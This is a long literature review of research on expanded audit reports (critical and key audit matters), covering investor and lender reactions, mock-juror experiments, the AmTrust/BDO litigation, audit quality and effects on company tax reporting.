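Burke, Hoitash, Hoitash and Xiao (2023), in *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, found that US critical audit matters (CAMs) gave the market no additional information on average. They also built models to predict which CAMs a company would have, so they could examine unexpected ones separately. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of US evidence, investors did react to unexpected matters. Lennox and colleagues found no such reaction in Britain, so it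 is too early to conclude that investors generally react to unexpected matters.

*The art of conversation* reviews work by Klevak and colleagues (2020), who found that the characteristics of CAMs were related to returns, volatility, analysts' recommendations and the spread of analysts' forecasts. Their study covers only July 2019 to May 2020, with no earlier period for comparison. Complicated companies have more complicated CAMs, and their earnings are harder to forecast regardless of the CAMs.

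France introduced the oldest of these reforms, "justifications of assessments", in 2003. Bédard and colleagues (2019) did not find that investors reacted more strongly to annual reports after the change. This is much the same result as for later reforms, although France has a different legal system. *The art of conversation* treats the French study as related evidence because France's rule developed separately.

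### Loan terms

Lenders may use an audit report differently from shareholders. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have a 1% chance of default and half have a 5% chance, and the bank loses the whole loan if a borrower defaults. If the bank cannot tell them apart, it must charge everyone about 3% interest to cover its losses. Some safe companies will find that too expensive and stop borrowing, which leaves the bank with riskier customers and forces it to charge still more. An audit report that helped the bank identify safe companies could reduce this problem, which economists call adverse selection.

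In *The art of conversation*, Porumb and colleagues (2019) found that British companies received less strict loan terms after adopting expanded audit reports. Companies with fewer risks in their reports also received somewhat better terms, which suggests that lenders used the number of risks to judge how risky a borrower was.

The result is surprising because a bank can ask a borrower for forecasts and internal accounts that shareholders never see, so it should need a public report less. But a loan officer assesses one company at a time and may read the audit report more closely than most shareholders do. Lenders also care mainly about the chance of a large loss, which is close to what a list of risks describes.

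The finding that companies with fewer risks borrowed on better terms has the same weakness as the studies linking risks to the cost of equity. Safer companies would probably have borrowed more cheaply under the old audit report too. The general easing of terms is harder to explain that way, but researchers observe terms only for companies that took out loans, and the mix of borrowers can change from year to year. Researchers would need similar results from other countries to show that lenders learn more from expanded reports than shareholders do.

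### What the averages can hide

Companies publish the audit report inside a much longer annual report, so investors may be reacting to something else in it. For example, several studies found that share prices fell after going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive. *The art of conversation* reports that Myers and colleagues (2018) then showed that most of the fall in the United States came from other news that companies released at the same time, especially their earnings. If even a warning of possible collapse adds little to the news around it, a routine CAM about revenue is unlikely to produce a visible reaction of its own.

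British data make it easier to separate investors' reaction to the audit report from their reaction to earnings, because the earnings announcement usually comes first and already contains most of the figures. Reid examined 40 of these announcements and found they averaged 42 pages. But the later annual report also contains new material besides the audit report, including reports from board committees and any notes the company improved because of the new rule.

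Studies by Reid and by Goh and colleagues both found stronger effects at companies that few analysts follow, so averages may also hide reactions at those companies. The first British rule mainly covered larger companies, whose investors needed the reports least.

Britain extended the rule to AIM companies in 2017, which allowed a good test of this idea. These companies are smaller and riskier than premium companies, and investors have fewer other sources of information about them, so the researchers who reported the first British null result expected AIM investors to benefit more. An early version of their paper, *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies*, reported only a marginal increase in trading volume, and this result depended heavily on how they measured volume. The later version, *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies*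 (2025), concluded that the reports had negligible information value.

This counts strongly against the view that expanded reports mainly help investors in neglected companies. It doesn't settle the question, because many small companies' shares trade rarely, which makes a reaction hard to detect. AIM companies are also monitored privately, so their investors may know more than the limited public coverage suggests.

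## Experiments with investors and jurors

In several experiments, people who read an expanded audit report changed their view of a company, although share prices mostly do not react when real reports come out. Disclosing a critical audit matter (CAM) led mock jurors to blame the auditor less for a failed audit in some experiments and more in others.

Researchers usually write several versions of one company's documents, identical except for the passage they want to test, and assign participants to them at random. If readers of the version with a CAM decide differently, the CAM is the likely cause, because both groups saw the same earnings and market. Experiments also let researchers test regulators' draft wording before the rules took effect, as *The art of conversation* points out.

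### Investment decisions

Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) recruited business school graduates who invested in individual shares. One group read a standard audit report, and another read one with a CAM about the uncertainty in management's estimates of fair value, the price that assets would fetch in a sale. A third group read the same information in management's notes to the financial statements. Participants who read the CAM were more likely to change their investment decision than either other group. They typically stopped investing in the company, according to Gold and Heilmann's (2019) review of 22 early studies, *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)*.

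The comparison with the notes is the most useful part of the design. If participants had reacted only to the facts, the source should not have mattered. Participants evidently gave the auditor's words more weight than management's, or noticed them more.

A final version added a paragraph explaining how the auditor had resolved the matter, which weakened the effect. US auditors must describe how they responded to a CAM but need not report the outcome, so real CAMs may alarm readers less than an unresolved warning would.

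The experiment had 141 participants and at least four versions, so no more than about 35 people read each version if the groups were equal. For a yes-or-no decision, two groups of 35 would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. An experiment this small can show that a large effect exists under its own conditions, but it gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

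Gold and Heilmann also describe two experiments with weaker results for ordinary investors. Carver and Trinkle (2017) found that CAMs made the audit report harder to read and did not change how 150 nonprofessional investors valued the company. But CAMs lowered participants' trust in managers when earnings had just met analysts' forecasts. Readers have most reason for suspicion then, because a slightly optimistic estimate could have been enough to meet the forecast.

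Köhler, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2016) gave different versions of a key audit matter (KAM) to 89 professional and 69 nonprofessional investors, most of them German. The professionals' assessment of the company's economic situation changed with the wording, but the nonprofessionals' did not, possibly because they had trouble interpreting the KAM.

Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020), in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, tested how MBA students, financial analysts and attorneys reacted to CAMs before learning of any error. A CAM lowered participants' confidence in the area it named, but an early account from the University of Texas at Austin reported that their confidence in the financial statements as a whole stayed the same. Participants could apparently worry about one estimate and still accept the audit opinion, which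 is how regulators wanted people to read a CAM.

Readers may also react to how unusual a matter is. In *Effects of Critical Audit Matter (CAM) Industry Norm and Auditor—CEO Social Tie* (2025), nonprofessional investors recruited online judged a company's reporting least risky when its CAM matched the industry norm and the auditor had no social tie to the chief executive. This supports the argument that auditors have a reason to copy their competitors.

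### Where readers look

An expanded report might help readers find the important notes even if it contains no new facts. Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) tested this with an eye-tracker, which records where a person looks and for how long. They had 98 graduate accounting students in Canada act as bank loan officers. They varied whether the audit report contained no KAMs, one or three, and whether each KAM came with an overview of the auditor's procedures.

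Students who saw KAMs reached the related notes sooner and paid them relatively more attention. Those who saw several KAMs also paid less attention to the rest of the financial statements.

Gold and Heilmann take the shift as a sign that KAMs can help investors navigate a long report. Sirois and colleagues are more cautious, because the harm depends on whether the neglected pages matter to the decision. For example, a lender who studies the notes on goodwill, revenue and tax may miss a loan that falls due in six months. The auditor chose those three topics as KAMs because they were hard to audit, whereas the loan's repayment date was probably easy to check.

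The experiment gives some support for keeping lists of critical audit matters (CAMs) short. Auditors in the United States now usually report one CAM. If they choose the right one, it should distract readers less than three would.

Jarvinen, Myllymaki and colleagues tracked the eyes of working loan officers and found that they gave significantly more attention to the audit report when it warned that the company might not survive. The effect was stronger when one of the four largest audit firms had signed the report. Such warnings are much rarer and more serious than ordinary KAMs, so we cannot infer from this result whether loan officers would study a routine paragraph about revenue.

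### When the auditor gives a finding

Elliott, Fanning and Peecher (2020), in *Do Investors Value Higher Financial Reporting Quality*, tested how people would use an auditor's view of management's estimates.

Elmaghrabi (2022) reviews the experiment in *Do investors value higher reporting quality* and reports that the participants were about 325 students near the end of a university course on analysing financial statements. Each student received the accounts of two invented medical equipment companies. One had kept its warranty and bad-debt expenses at the same percentage of sales as the year before. The other had lowered both percentages, which gave it faster earnings growth and a higher profit margin.

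Both companies received clean opinions, and both audit reports named warranties and bad debts as CAMs. Some students also read a commentary in which the auditor placed the first company's estimates in the middle of the acceptable range and the second company's at the lowest acceptable level.

The difference can be large even when both figures are acceptable. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million, and its auditor would accept any warranty expense from 2% to 4% of sales. Managers who choose 2% instead of 3% add $1 million to pre-tax profit and still get a clean opinion.

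Students first estimated what each company's shares were worth, using a formula based on book value and future profits. They then stated the most they would pay for a share if they had inherited $100,000. Elliott and colleagues expected the price to depend on two things:

Price offered = f(estimated value) + g(perceived reporting quality)

If a student valued a share at $20 but would pay $21, the extra $1 would come from the second term.

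Even without the commentary, students marked down earnings more for the company with optimistic estimates than for the one with balanced estimates, so they had noticed the optimism themselves. The commentary widened this gap slightly. It also made students more likely to bid above their own valuation for the company with balanced estimates than for the other one, whereas without it slightly more of them did so for the company with optimistic estimates.

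Students did not reward the more careful company when the auditor merely named warranties and bad debts as CAMs, but they did when the auditor also told them where the estimates fell. US rules do not require auditors to disclose this.

The researchers think investors see good reporting as a form of cooperation and reward it. In Gies College of Business' *Auditor commentary reveals high value investors place on high financial reporting quality* (2019), Peecher says it is hard in practice to tell "who is really cooperating and who is not". Students who read the commentary also expressed more admiration for the company with balanced estimates and thought its managers were more objective. A statistical model linked these attitudes to the higher bids through a rating of how cooperative the managers seemed.

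Another possible explanation is that managers who choose balanced warranty estimates may be honest about other figures too, which would make their shares less risky. A student who had left that risk out of the valuation formula could reasonably bid more to account for it. The researchers assigned the commentary at random but measured perceived cooperation without varying it, so their evidence that the commentary affected bids is stronger than their evidence that perceived cooperation was the reason.

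*The art of conversation* also cites an experiment by Dennis and colleagues (2019), who found that managers' and auditors' disclosures about the same issue gave investors different information relevant to a company's value. The paper concludes from the two studies that investors could respond to information that helps them grade a company's reporting.

### Bank directors

Boolaky and Quick (2016), in *Bank Directors’ Perceptions of Expanded Auditor's Reports*, tested a more experienced group, 105 directors of German banks. The researchers varied three parts of the audit report: KAMs, the materiality level, and a figure for the level of assurance the auditor had obtained. The directors then judged the quality of the financial statements, the audit and the audit report, and decided whether to approve a loan.

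Neither KAMs nor the materiality level had a significant effect. Stating the level of assurance improved the directors' view of quality and made them more likely to grant the loan. When the report also stated the materiality level, the level of assurance did less to raise their confidence in the company's reporting or their willingness to lend.

The assurance figure had the strongest effect, which is odd because auditors aim for a similarly high level of assurance in every audit. The figure would therefore do little to help a lender choose between two borrowers. The directors may have found a number more comforting than the phrase "reasonable assurance", even though it was not specific to the company. Disclosing materiality may have undermined that comfort by reminding them that an audit can leave errors uncorrected.

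Boolaky and Quick's experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of KAMs. If it compared two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, though statistical controls could lower that threshold. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that KAMs explain why British companies got easier loan terms after 2013.

### Why share prices do not follow

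Participants in an experiment have to read the report, or at least have it in front of them, while most shareholders can ignore it. This difference alone could make a large effect in the laboratory hard to detect outside it. Suppose that a CAM increases the proportion of participants who sell from 20% to 40%. Outside the laboratory, perhaps one shareholder in ten reads the audit report, and three-quarters of those readers already know about the risk. If only the readers who didn't know about it react, the proportion of all shareholders who sell rises by 20 percentage points × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.5 percentage points. Other investors who think the shares are worth the old price can buy them, and the price may not move.

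Researchers also leave out most other sources of information. A participant might get a page of background and a few pages of accounts, while a real investor can also read earnings announcements, analysts' notes and past annual reports. British companies had already disclosed the vast majority of the risks that their auditors later named.

Prior disclosure is not a complete explanation, though, because Christensen and colleagues found that the graduates in their experiment reacted more strongly to the auditor's paragraph than to the same information in management's notes. If the whole market behaved like those graduates, share prices would move when an auditor singled out a risk the company had already described. Professional investors may read the notes more carefully than the graduates did, so the auditor's emphasis adds little. They may also take a clean opinion to mean that the auditor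 resolved the matter, much as a resolution paragraph reassured the graduates.

The use of students and amateurs explains less of the gap than it might seem. Professional investors responded to KAMs in the experiment by Köhler and colleagues, although nonprofessionals did not, and the participants in Kachelmeier and colleagues' study included financial analysts. Competition may explain the difference. An analyst studying an invented company alone gets the first useful information from the audit report, whereas rival analysts of a real listed company have been looking for such information all year.

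Finally, researchers write CAMs that contain information worth reacting to, whereas real auditors often work from templates. Elliott and colleagues tested commentary that was more revealing than anything most auditors publish. The market has rarely had a chance to react to such reports, so its lack of reaction to generic CAMs does not contradict their result.

### Warning the investor or incriminating the auditor

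Auditors worried about jurors, who see the report after something has gone wrong. Suppose an auditor names a bank's loan losses as a CAM and gives a clean opinion. A year later the bank admits that it understated those losses, and shareholders sue the auditor.

A CAM makes a misstatement look easier to foresee, and the verdict depends on whether jurors think mainly about the investor's foresight or the auditor's. One juror may think that the auditor warned the shareholders, who bought the shares anyway and should bear some of the loss. Kachelmeier, in the University of Texas account, compares a CAM to a product warning that shifts some of the risk to the user. Another juror may think that the auditor knew exactly where the danger was and still missed the error.

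Kachelmeier and colleagues found support for the forewarning argument. After learning of a misstatement, participants held the auditor less responsible if a CAM had covered the same area. A second study, with students as mock jurors, showed that this effect came from CAMs about uncertain measurements and not from those about categorical decisions, where the accounting either fits a category or does not.

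The distinction makes sense. A reader who learns that loan losses are very uncertain can expect the final figure to differ from the estimate, even after a good audit. But if the question is whether a contract counts as a sale or a loan, there is no range of reasonable amounts, and the auditor has to get the answer right however difficult it is. A warning that the auditor found the question difficult gives the investor little idea of what could go wrong.

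*The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016) found that CAMs could increase the auditor's liability. The paper's explanation is that jurors hold auditors more responsible when the auditors seem to have had more control over the accounting treatment. For example, an old US rule treated a lease as a purchase if it covered at least 75% of the asset's life. If a lease covered 74%, jurors might think that the auditor had no choice but to accept management's treatment. A looser rule, based on whether the lease covered most of the asset's life, would leave the auditor more discretion and more responsibility for the outcome. A CAM can have a similar effect under the precise rule, because it presents the treatment as something the auditor had to judge.

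Under precise standards, CAMs increased auditor liability even when they were unrelated to the misstatement. The increase was smaller under imprecise standards, presumably because jurors already thought the auditor had a choice.

A dissertation, *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model*, reports a similar result for emphasis paragraphs. Mock jurors found against the auditor more often when the report contained one, whether or not it discussed the misstated account. The paragraph's content did not affect the damages they awarded. Neither forewarning nor the idea that the auditor knew about the error can explain why an unrelated paragraph would increase blame. Jurors may have thought that an auditor who singled out one item could have singled out the misstated account instead.

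Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016), as described by Gold and Heilmann, found that CAMs reduced the auditor's liability only if the misstatement would otherwise have been relatively hard to foresee. A probable reason is that investors do not benefit from a warning about an obvious danger. For example, shareholders do not need the auditor to tell them that a lender's loans are risky if its customers have plainly stopped repaying them.

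The general wording of the report matters too. In *The Importance of Clarification of Auditors' Responsibilities*, Backof, Bowlin and Goodson found that jurors judged an auditor more negligent when the report contained a related CAM, unless it also explained what "reasonable assurance" means. The explanation made jurors think that the auditor had less personal control over the misstatement. International standards require such an explanation, but the PCAOB left it out of its final rule, so American auditors of listed companies use the version that led jurors to judge the auditor more harshly. However, an early version of the study had only 63 participants. If they were split equally into four groups, each group would have about 16 people, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect.

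Vinson, Robertson and Cockrell found that jurors judged an auditor more negligent if it had removed a CAM before the misstatement came to light, and most negligent if it had first reported the CAM for several years. The earlier reports showed that the auditor had long known about the risk, but the latest one gave investors no warning.

The table gives the circumstances in which each result appeared. The participant numbers come from Gold and Heilmann, who in some cases reviewed earlier versions of the studies.

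| Circumstances | Effect of the CAM on blame | Researchers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in an uncertain estimate that the CAM named | Lower | Kachelmeier and colleagues | 70 attorneys, 50 analysts and 150 MBA students, in the first study |
| Error hard to foresee without the CAM | Lower | Brasel and colleagues | 528 people recruited online |
| Precise accounting standard | Higher, even if the CAM is unrelated | Gimbar and colleagues | 234 students |
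| No explanation of reasonable assurance | Higher | Backof and colleagues | 63 undergraduates |
| Auditor drops a CAM before the error emerges | Higher than if it had kept the CAM | Vinson and colleagues | 168 people recruited online |

An auditor should therefore expect the most protection from a CAM about a very uncertain estimate, especially if few outsiders would have predicted the eventual error, and the least from a CAM about whether the company followed a clear rule. Most of the common CAM topics, such as goodwill and credit losses, involve uncertain estimates. Revenue can involve both an estimate and a rule, since an auditor may have to judge how much a contract will earn and whether the company can record the sale yet.

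Some experiments found no effect. Brown, Majors and Peecher (2020), in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment*, build on earlier research showing that jurors are too harsh on auditors when fraud emerges after a clean opinion. They predicted that jurors would blame auditors less if the audit report included a related CAM, or if a legal rule stopped jurors from second-guessing judgments made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. But their 2016 working paper, with 239 online participants and 116 law students, had found no significant overall effect of CAMs.

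Few disputes with auditors reach a jury, because most end in dismissal or settlement. But lawyers negotiate with a possible verdict in mind. If an auditor faces damages of $50 million, and a CAM lowers its chance of losing from 50% to 40%, its expected damages fall from $25 million to $20 million. It can then insist on a smaller settlement.

*The art of conversation* suggests that this could lead auditors to report many CAMs as legal protection. The falling number of CAMs in the United States is hard to reconcile with that prediction. Auditors may doubt that the protection would extend to real trials, because mock jurors usually read a short summary alone instead of hearing expert witnesses for days and deliberating with other jurors.

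### The AmTrust case

A lawsuit against the audit firm BDO raised the more basic question of whether the standard wording of an audit opinion matters to investors at all. BDO had given a clean opinion on the 2013 accounts of AmTrust Financial Services, a US insurer that later restated several years of results. Investors alleged that BDO had signed the opinion before finishing important parts of its work, although the opinion stated that the audit had followed PCAOB standards.

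In August 2023, in *New England Carpenters v. DeCarlo*, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' fraud claim against BDO. The court reasoned that BDO's statement was too general for a reasonable investor to rely on, and that the investors had not linked the unfinished work to particular errors in AmTrust's accounts. The boilerplate that people had long complained about now served as a defence, because if nobody relied on it, an auditor could use it falsely without misleading anyone in a way the law recognised.

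After the SEC urged it to reconsider, the court issued a revised opinion in December 2024 that let the claim against BDO proceed. The court accepted that investors could find an auditor's standard statement important, even though nearly every company's report contains it, because it assures them that the audited figures are reliable. The court did not decide whether BDO was liable.

BDO's report on AmTrust contained no CAMs because the requirement was still years away, but the rulings affect the incentives of auditors who write CAMs. Under the 2023 reasoning, CAMs could have become the only part of a clean audit report specific enough to support a fraud claim, which would have given auditors a strong reason to keep them vague. The revised ruling weakens that reason because the audit opinion can now support a claim.

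Vague wording may still feel safer to auditors, because it gives investors' lawyers less to check. The juror experiments offer little guidance on a case like AmTrust, where BDO was accused of misdescribing its work, because they concern auditors who missed an error. Jurors in most of the experiments also judged negligence or responsibility, whereas the fraud claim against BDO required the investors to show intent or recklessness.

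## Effects on audits and company disclosure

Expanded audit reports could make auditors and managers more careful even if no investor read them. American companies rewrote the notes that their critical audit matters (CAMs) refer to. There is much less evidence that audits improved, and one experiment suggests that auditors are more lenient about an estimate once they have publicly identified it.

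### How researchers approximate audit quality

Researchers rarely see audit files, so they look for signs of weak auditing in the published accounts. The clearest sign is a restatement, in which a company corrects figures that its auditor had passed. But restatements are rare and can take years to appear, so studies of a new rule rely on measures that are available sooner but are less precise.

Most use abnormal accruals, another name for the discretionary accruals that Gutierrez and colleagues measured in Britain:

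Abnormal accruals = actual accruals − accruals predicted from sales growth, equipment and profitability

Suppose a company with assets of £1 billion reports a profit of £90 million but collects only £60 million in cash. Its accruals are the difference, £30 million. If the equation predicts accruals of £10 million, the other £20 million, or 2% of assets, is abnormal. Managers may have booked sales too early, or a large customer may have paid in January instead of December. Researchers usually ignore whether the figure is positive or negative, since managers can also understate profit in a good year to make the next year's profit look better.

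Researchers also count how many companies narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. A manager whose company is half a penny a share short can often make up the difference by changing an estimate, such as the allowance for bad debts. If auditors resist such changes more, fewer companies should narrowly beat forecasts.

### The dispute over British audits

British audits seemed to improve after the 2013 rule. *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2015) compares premium-listed companies' last year before the rule with their first year under it. Average abnormal accruals at 227 companies fell from 7.8% to 5.9% of assets. Among 344 companies, the share that beat the latest forecast by no more than a cent fell from 34.0% to 25.9%. Both changes remained significant after the researchers allowed for size, profitability, debt and other characteristics.

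Neither of the two comparison groups, American companies and those on AIM (London's market for smaller companies), showed a similar improvement. Both measures also improved more in the rule's first year than in the year before it, although the evidence for this was weak for forecasts.

The improvement seemed to cost little. Audit fees rose by 3.4%, but this was no more than the rise at AIM companies or in the previous year. Auditors also signed their reports about as quickly as before. These findings partly answer critics such as the accounting firm BDO, which had warned that extra reporting could put pressure on audit quality.

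Reid and colleagues suggest that auditors and audit committees gained leverage over managers without doing more work. An auditor who can describe a disputed estimate in public is better able to persuade managers to accept a more cautious figure, and the threat of disclosure could work even if the auditor never carried it out.

Gutierrez and colleagues, who covered two years on each side of the change instead of one, found no such improvement. When they tried to find out why the two studies disagreed, the fall in abnormal accruals depended on how they calculated the accruals and which years they included, according to the lecture *The art of conversation*. They could not reproduce the result for forecasts at all, or a finding Reid's team had added by 2019 that share prices responded more strongly to earnings surprises under the new rule. The lecture's author is not neutral here, but a result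 that disappears under a different calculation is weak evidence that audits improved.

The size of the abnormal accruals is another reason for doubt. In Reid and colleagues' sample, they averaged 6.8% of assets over the two years. British auditors set materiality at an average of 0.6% of assets, according to IFAC. If abnormal accruals were all errors, the average company would have misstated its accounts by about 11 times the amount its auditor considered material. Yet auditors issued only six qualified opinions on premium companies in the year before the rule. Most abnormal accruals must therefore come from ordinary business that the equation fails to predict, and a small change in the equation can easily create or remove an effect.

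Even a real improvement might have had a cause other than the expanded audit reports. The revised governance code also changed audit committees' reports and required the 350 largest companies to put their audits out to tender at least every ten years or explain why they had not. An auditor that will soon have to compete for its job may change how it works, regardless of its report format. A comparison with AIM companies can't remove these influences because the code did not apply to AIM companies.

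*The art of conversation* gives reasons why the rule might have had no effect on audit quality. Auditors will do better work only if doing so costs them less than the lawsuits and damage to reputation it would prevent. The report must also be able to expose poor work that outsiders would not otherwise notice, which a list of standard procedures rarely does.

*The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* found that the rule had negligible effects on audit quality and cost when AIM companies later came under it. These companies' audit reports were shorter and contained fewer key audit matters (KAMs) than those of larger companies, so the rule also required less of their auditors in practice.

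### Results from other countries

Studies elsewhere are just as divided, but the favorable ones tend to have weaker comparisons. *The art of conversation* describes a New Zealand study by Li and colleagues (2019), who found better audits and higher fees. They had no comparison group, and their samples contained only 91 and 122 annual observations. Audit fees rise in most years, so an increase after the rule took effect is weak evidence that the rule caused it.

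Zeng and colleagues (2020) reported better audits in mainland China, using the small set of companies also listed in Hong Kong as their comparison group. Liao and colleagues compared far more companies across mainland China and Hong Kong and found no change in audit quality in either market. Bédard and colleagues found no change in abnormal accruals or audit fees after France's 2003 reform. Burke and colleagues found no overall change in audit quality among large American companies.

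Audit fees vary with what auditors write. Chen, Nelson, Wang and Yu (2020) found higher fees in Hong Kong where KAMs were more complex. Rousseau and Zehms (2020) found that British audit partners have recognisable styles in the matters they report, and that these styles are linked to the fees they can charge. The partner explained 10% to 19% of the variation in the number, range of topics and language of KAMs, while the audit firm explained only 2% to 5%. These findings offer some support for the idea that a distinctive report helps an auditor's reputation. But complicated companies have more to report and cost more to audit, and they may seek out particular partners, so the reports themselves may not explain the differences in fees.

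### Changes to company notes

The evidence for a change in behavior is stronger in companies' own disclosures. CAMs refer to particular notes in the financial statements, so researchers can check whether the company changed those notes. In *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, Burke and colleagues used textual analysis and a difference-in-differences design and found significant changes in the notes that CAMs refer to.

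Managers revised the notes to their financial statements in anticipation of critical audit matters (CAMs), according to an American Accounting Association study. A company that learns from the draft audit report that its auditor will write about goodwill can add the discount rate to its goodwill note or explain its forecasts better. These revisions may partly explain why the same study found no new information for investors in the average CAM.

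Changes to a note don't necessarily improve it, since managers may add useful figures or just warnings that protect them if the estimate turns out wrong. *The art of conversation* raises the further objection that outsiders can't tell whether information passes from the audit report to the company's notes or in the other direction. The same event could also affect both, as when a large acquisition gives the company more to explain and the auditor more to test. The comparison with other disclosures makes coincidence less likely, but it can't show who influenced whom in a particular company.

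Andreicovici, Jeny and Lui (2020) found that companies with KAMs about goodwill wrote more about its risks and recorded write-offs more promptly in the following year. Prompter write-offs would be a larger benefit than longer notes, since managers often have reasons to postpone write-offs. But auditors are more likely to report goodwill as a KAM when it is close to a write-off, so some of those write-offs would have happened without the KAM.

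### What happened to tax accounts

Total accruals are a crude measure of the effect of an auditor's paragraph about one item. If the paragraph is about tax, its effect should appear in the tax figures but might not show up in a broad measure of earnings. Tax suits a test of a single item because companies publish detailed tax figures and managers have considerable discretion over them. Managers must estimate how much to set aside in case the authorities reject a tax deduction, and whether future profits will be large enough to use up past losses.

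A small cut in its tax estimate can let a company meet an earnings forecast it would otherwise miss. Suppose analysts expect a company with 50 million shares to pay tax at 25% and earn $1.52 a share, but its pre-tax profit comes in slightly low at $100 million. At a 25% tax rate, it would earn $1.50 a share and miss the forecast. If its managers lower the estimated tax bill from $25 million to $24 million, it earns $1.52 a share and meets the forecast.

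Drake, Goldman and colleagues (2021), in *Do firms reduce earnings management after a critical audit matter disclosure?*, looked for companies that met the earnings forecast only because they reported less tax expense than analysts expected. They compared 2018, the year before CAMs began, with 2019 among large American companies, just over a fifth of which had a CAM about tax. They used only reports available by 19 March 2020, so that pandemic lockdowns and emergency tax laws would not affect the results.

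Companies with a tax CAM became significantly less likely to use tax expense to reach forecasts in 2019, while the others showed no similar change. In a second test, companies that later received a tax CAM appeared to adjust their tax rate between the third and fourth quarters of 2018 to reach forecasts, but not in 2019. Tax CAMs were also associated with larger reserves for tax deductions claimed in earlier years. Raising such a reserve lowers profit, so managers seem to have become more cautious about positions they had already taken.

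Drake and colleagues found no rise in audit fees at these companies, but the companies' tax notes grew longer and used more words expressing uncertainty. The researchers take this as a hint that the notes changed mainly because managers reacted to outside attention, rather than because auditors did more work.

The effect did not last. Nathan Goldman, one of the researchers, told NC State University that the 2020 numbers "essentially shifted back" to their 2018 levels. He described 2019 as a slight bump while everyone adjusted to the rule. The pandemic complicates the comparison, because it disrupted profits and forecasts and may have given managers more reason to use tax to reach a target. Even so, one year of restraint is much less than the PCAOB hoped for. In the published paper, *Disclosure of tax-related critical audit matters and tax-related outcomes*, Drake, Goldman and colleagues (2024)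 also found no link in the first year between tax CAMs and broader measures of tax reporting.

### What British companies did about tax

A company can change its tax estimate without changing how much tax it tries to avoid. Researchers can use British data to test whether an auditor's attention changes the tax planning itself. In *The Importance of Topical Content in Understanding Expanded Audit Reporting*, Lynch, Mandell and Rousseau (2021) studied 4,321 annual reports from companies traded in London between 2013 and 2019, of which 659 had a KAM about tax. They read each of these KAMs and found that 74% dealt with uncertain tax positions, 54% with the complexity of operating in several countries, and 36% with deferred tax assets, which are future tax savings a company can use only if it earns enough profit.

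The topics matched the companies' circumstances. Auditors wrote about deferred tax assets more often where these were large, and about several jurisdictions more often where the company had its headquarters in a tax haven. Tax avoidance made a smaller difference. A company with an effective tax rate of 0.4% had a 17.4% chance of a tax KAM, compared with 15.3% for a company with a rate of 23.1%. (The effective tax rate is tax expense as a share of pre-tax profit.)

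Companies did not change their tax avoidance when a tax KAM first appeared or while it remained in the audit report. In the year after it disappeared, their effective tax rates fell by about seven percentage points more than those of companies that never had one. Lynch and colleagues suggest that managers had been waiting for the attention to end before taking more aggressive tax positions.

This would mean that publicity postpones tax avoidance instead of reducing it. But the estimate rests on only 91 cases in which a tax KAM ended, and seven points is very large when the average rate in the sample was 15.9%. An auditor may also drop a tax KAM because a dispute with the authorities has ended, and a settlement can lower the tax expense. The later version of the study, *The consequences of expanded audit reporting* (Lynch, Mandell and Rousseau, 2025), does not mention the finding in its abstract.

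The abstract still includes a more troubling result about tax services, some of which audit firms can sell to the companies they audit. In the 2021 version, companies with a tax KAM cut their purchases of these services from their auditors by about 6% in the year of the report and 7% in the next. When the KAM disappeared, purchases did not change that year but rose by 18% the year after.

The KAM disappeared before the company bought the tax advice, which Lynch and colleagues consider more consistent with an auditor that goes easy on a client in the hope of future fees. Tax advice can also end a KAM for innocent reasons, since the audit firm might learn more about the company's taxes or help it tidy up its records, and then find the audit easier, but in that case the advice should come first. Lynch and colleagues also read the earlier cuts as a punishment for auditors that reported the matter.

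The same sequence could also occur without any threat to the auditor's independence. An audit committee may think it improper to buy tax advice from an auditor that is publicly questioning the company's tax accounts, and resume buying it once the matter is closed. Data on fees alone can't show whether the changes in purchases reflect the committee's caution or pressure on the auditor.

Managers have a reason to want a tax KAM removed. Lynch and colleagues found that investors placed less value on tax avoidance and deferred tax assets at companies with one. Investors may have doubted those assets for the same reasons as the auditor, but a manager who blames the KAM for the discount will still want it removed.

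### Discipline or license

Experiments can isolate how managers and auditors respond to changes in the audit report, and their results are mixed. According to Drake and colleagues, Fuller, Joe and Luippold (2019) found that managers disclosed more themselves in response to CAMs. This is consistent with the changes Burke and colleagues found in real companies' notes.

Klueber, Gold and Pott (2018) found that KAMs made managers less likely to manage earnings only when the KAMs were highly precise. This matters in the United States, where many CAMs start from a template. A manager has little reason to avoid an optimistic estimate if the auditor will write only that it "evaluated significant assumptions". If precision restrains managers, most studies may have found no improvement in company accounts more because the disclosures were boilerplate than because disclosing the difficult parts of an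 audit is ineffective.

Publishing KAMs could also make auditors' work harder. Lynch and colleagues cite Cade and Hodge (2014), who studied managers' openness with auditors, to support the view that KAM rules can strain relations between managers and auditors. Auditors depend on managers for much of what they know about complicated estimates, but a manager may keep quiet about doubts over a contract if those doubts could appear in the audit report. Opponents of the British and American rules had made the same point.

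In an experiment by Asbahr and Ruhnke (2019), participants proposed smaller adjustments to an accounting estimate when it was reported as a KAM. According to *The art of conversation*, the researchers suggest that the KAM acts as a moral license, because auditors who have done the right thing by warning shareholders feel freer to accept the figure.

Reporting a KAM could make an auditor more willing to accept a doubtful estimate. If a company sets aside £40 million for a lawsuit and its auditor thinks £50 million is more realistic, the auditor might insist on the full £10 million increase when there is no KAM. After writing a KAM about how uncertain the outcome is, it might accept an increase of £6 million. Shareholders would get a warning but a less accurate figure. Legal incentives can have the same effect, because mock jurors in some experiments blamed auditors less for errors in uncertain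 estimates that a CAM had named. An auditor that expects this protection risks less by accepting the company's estimate.

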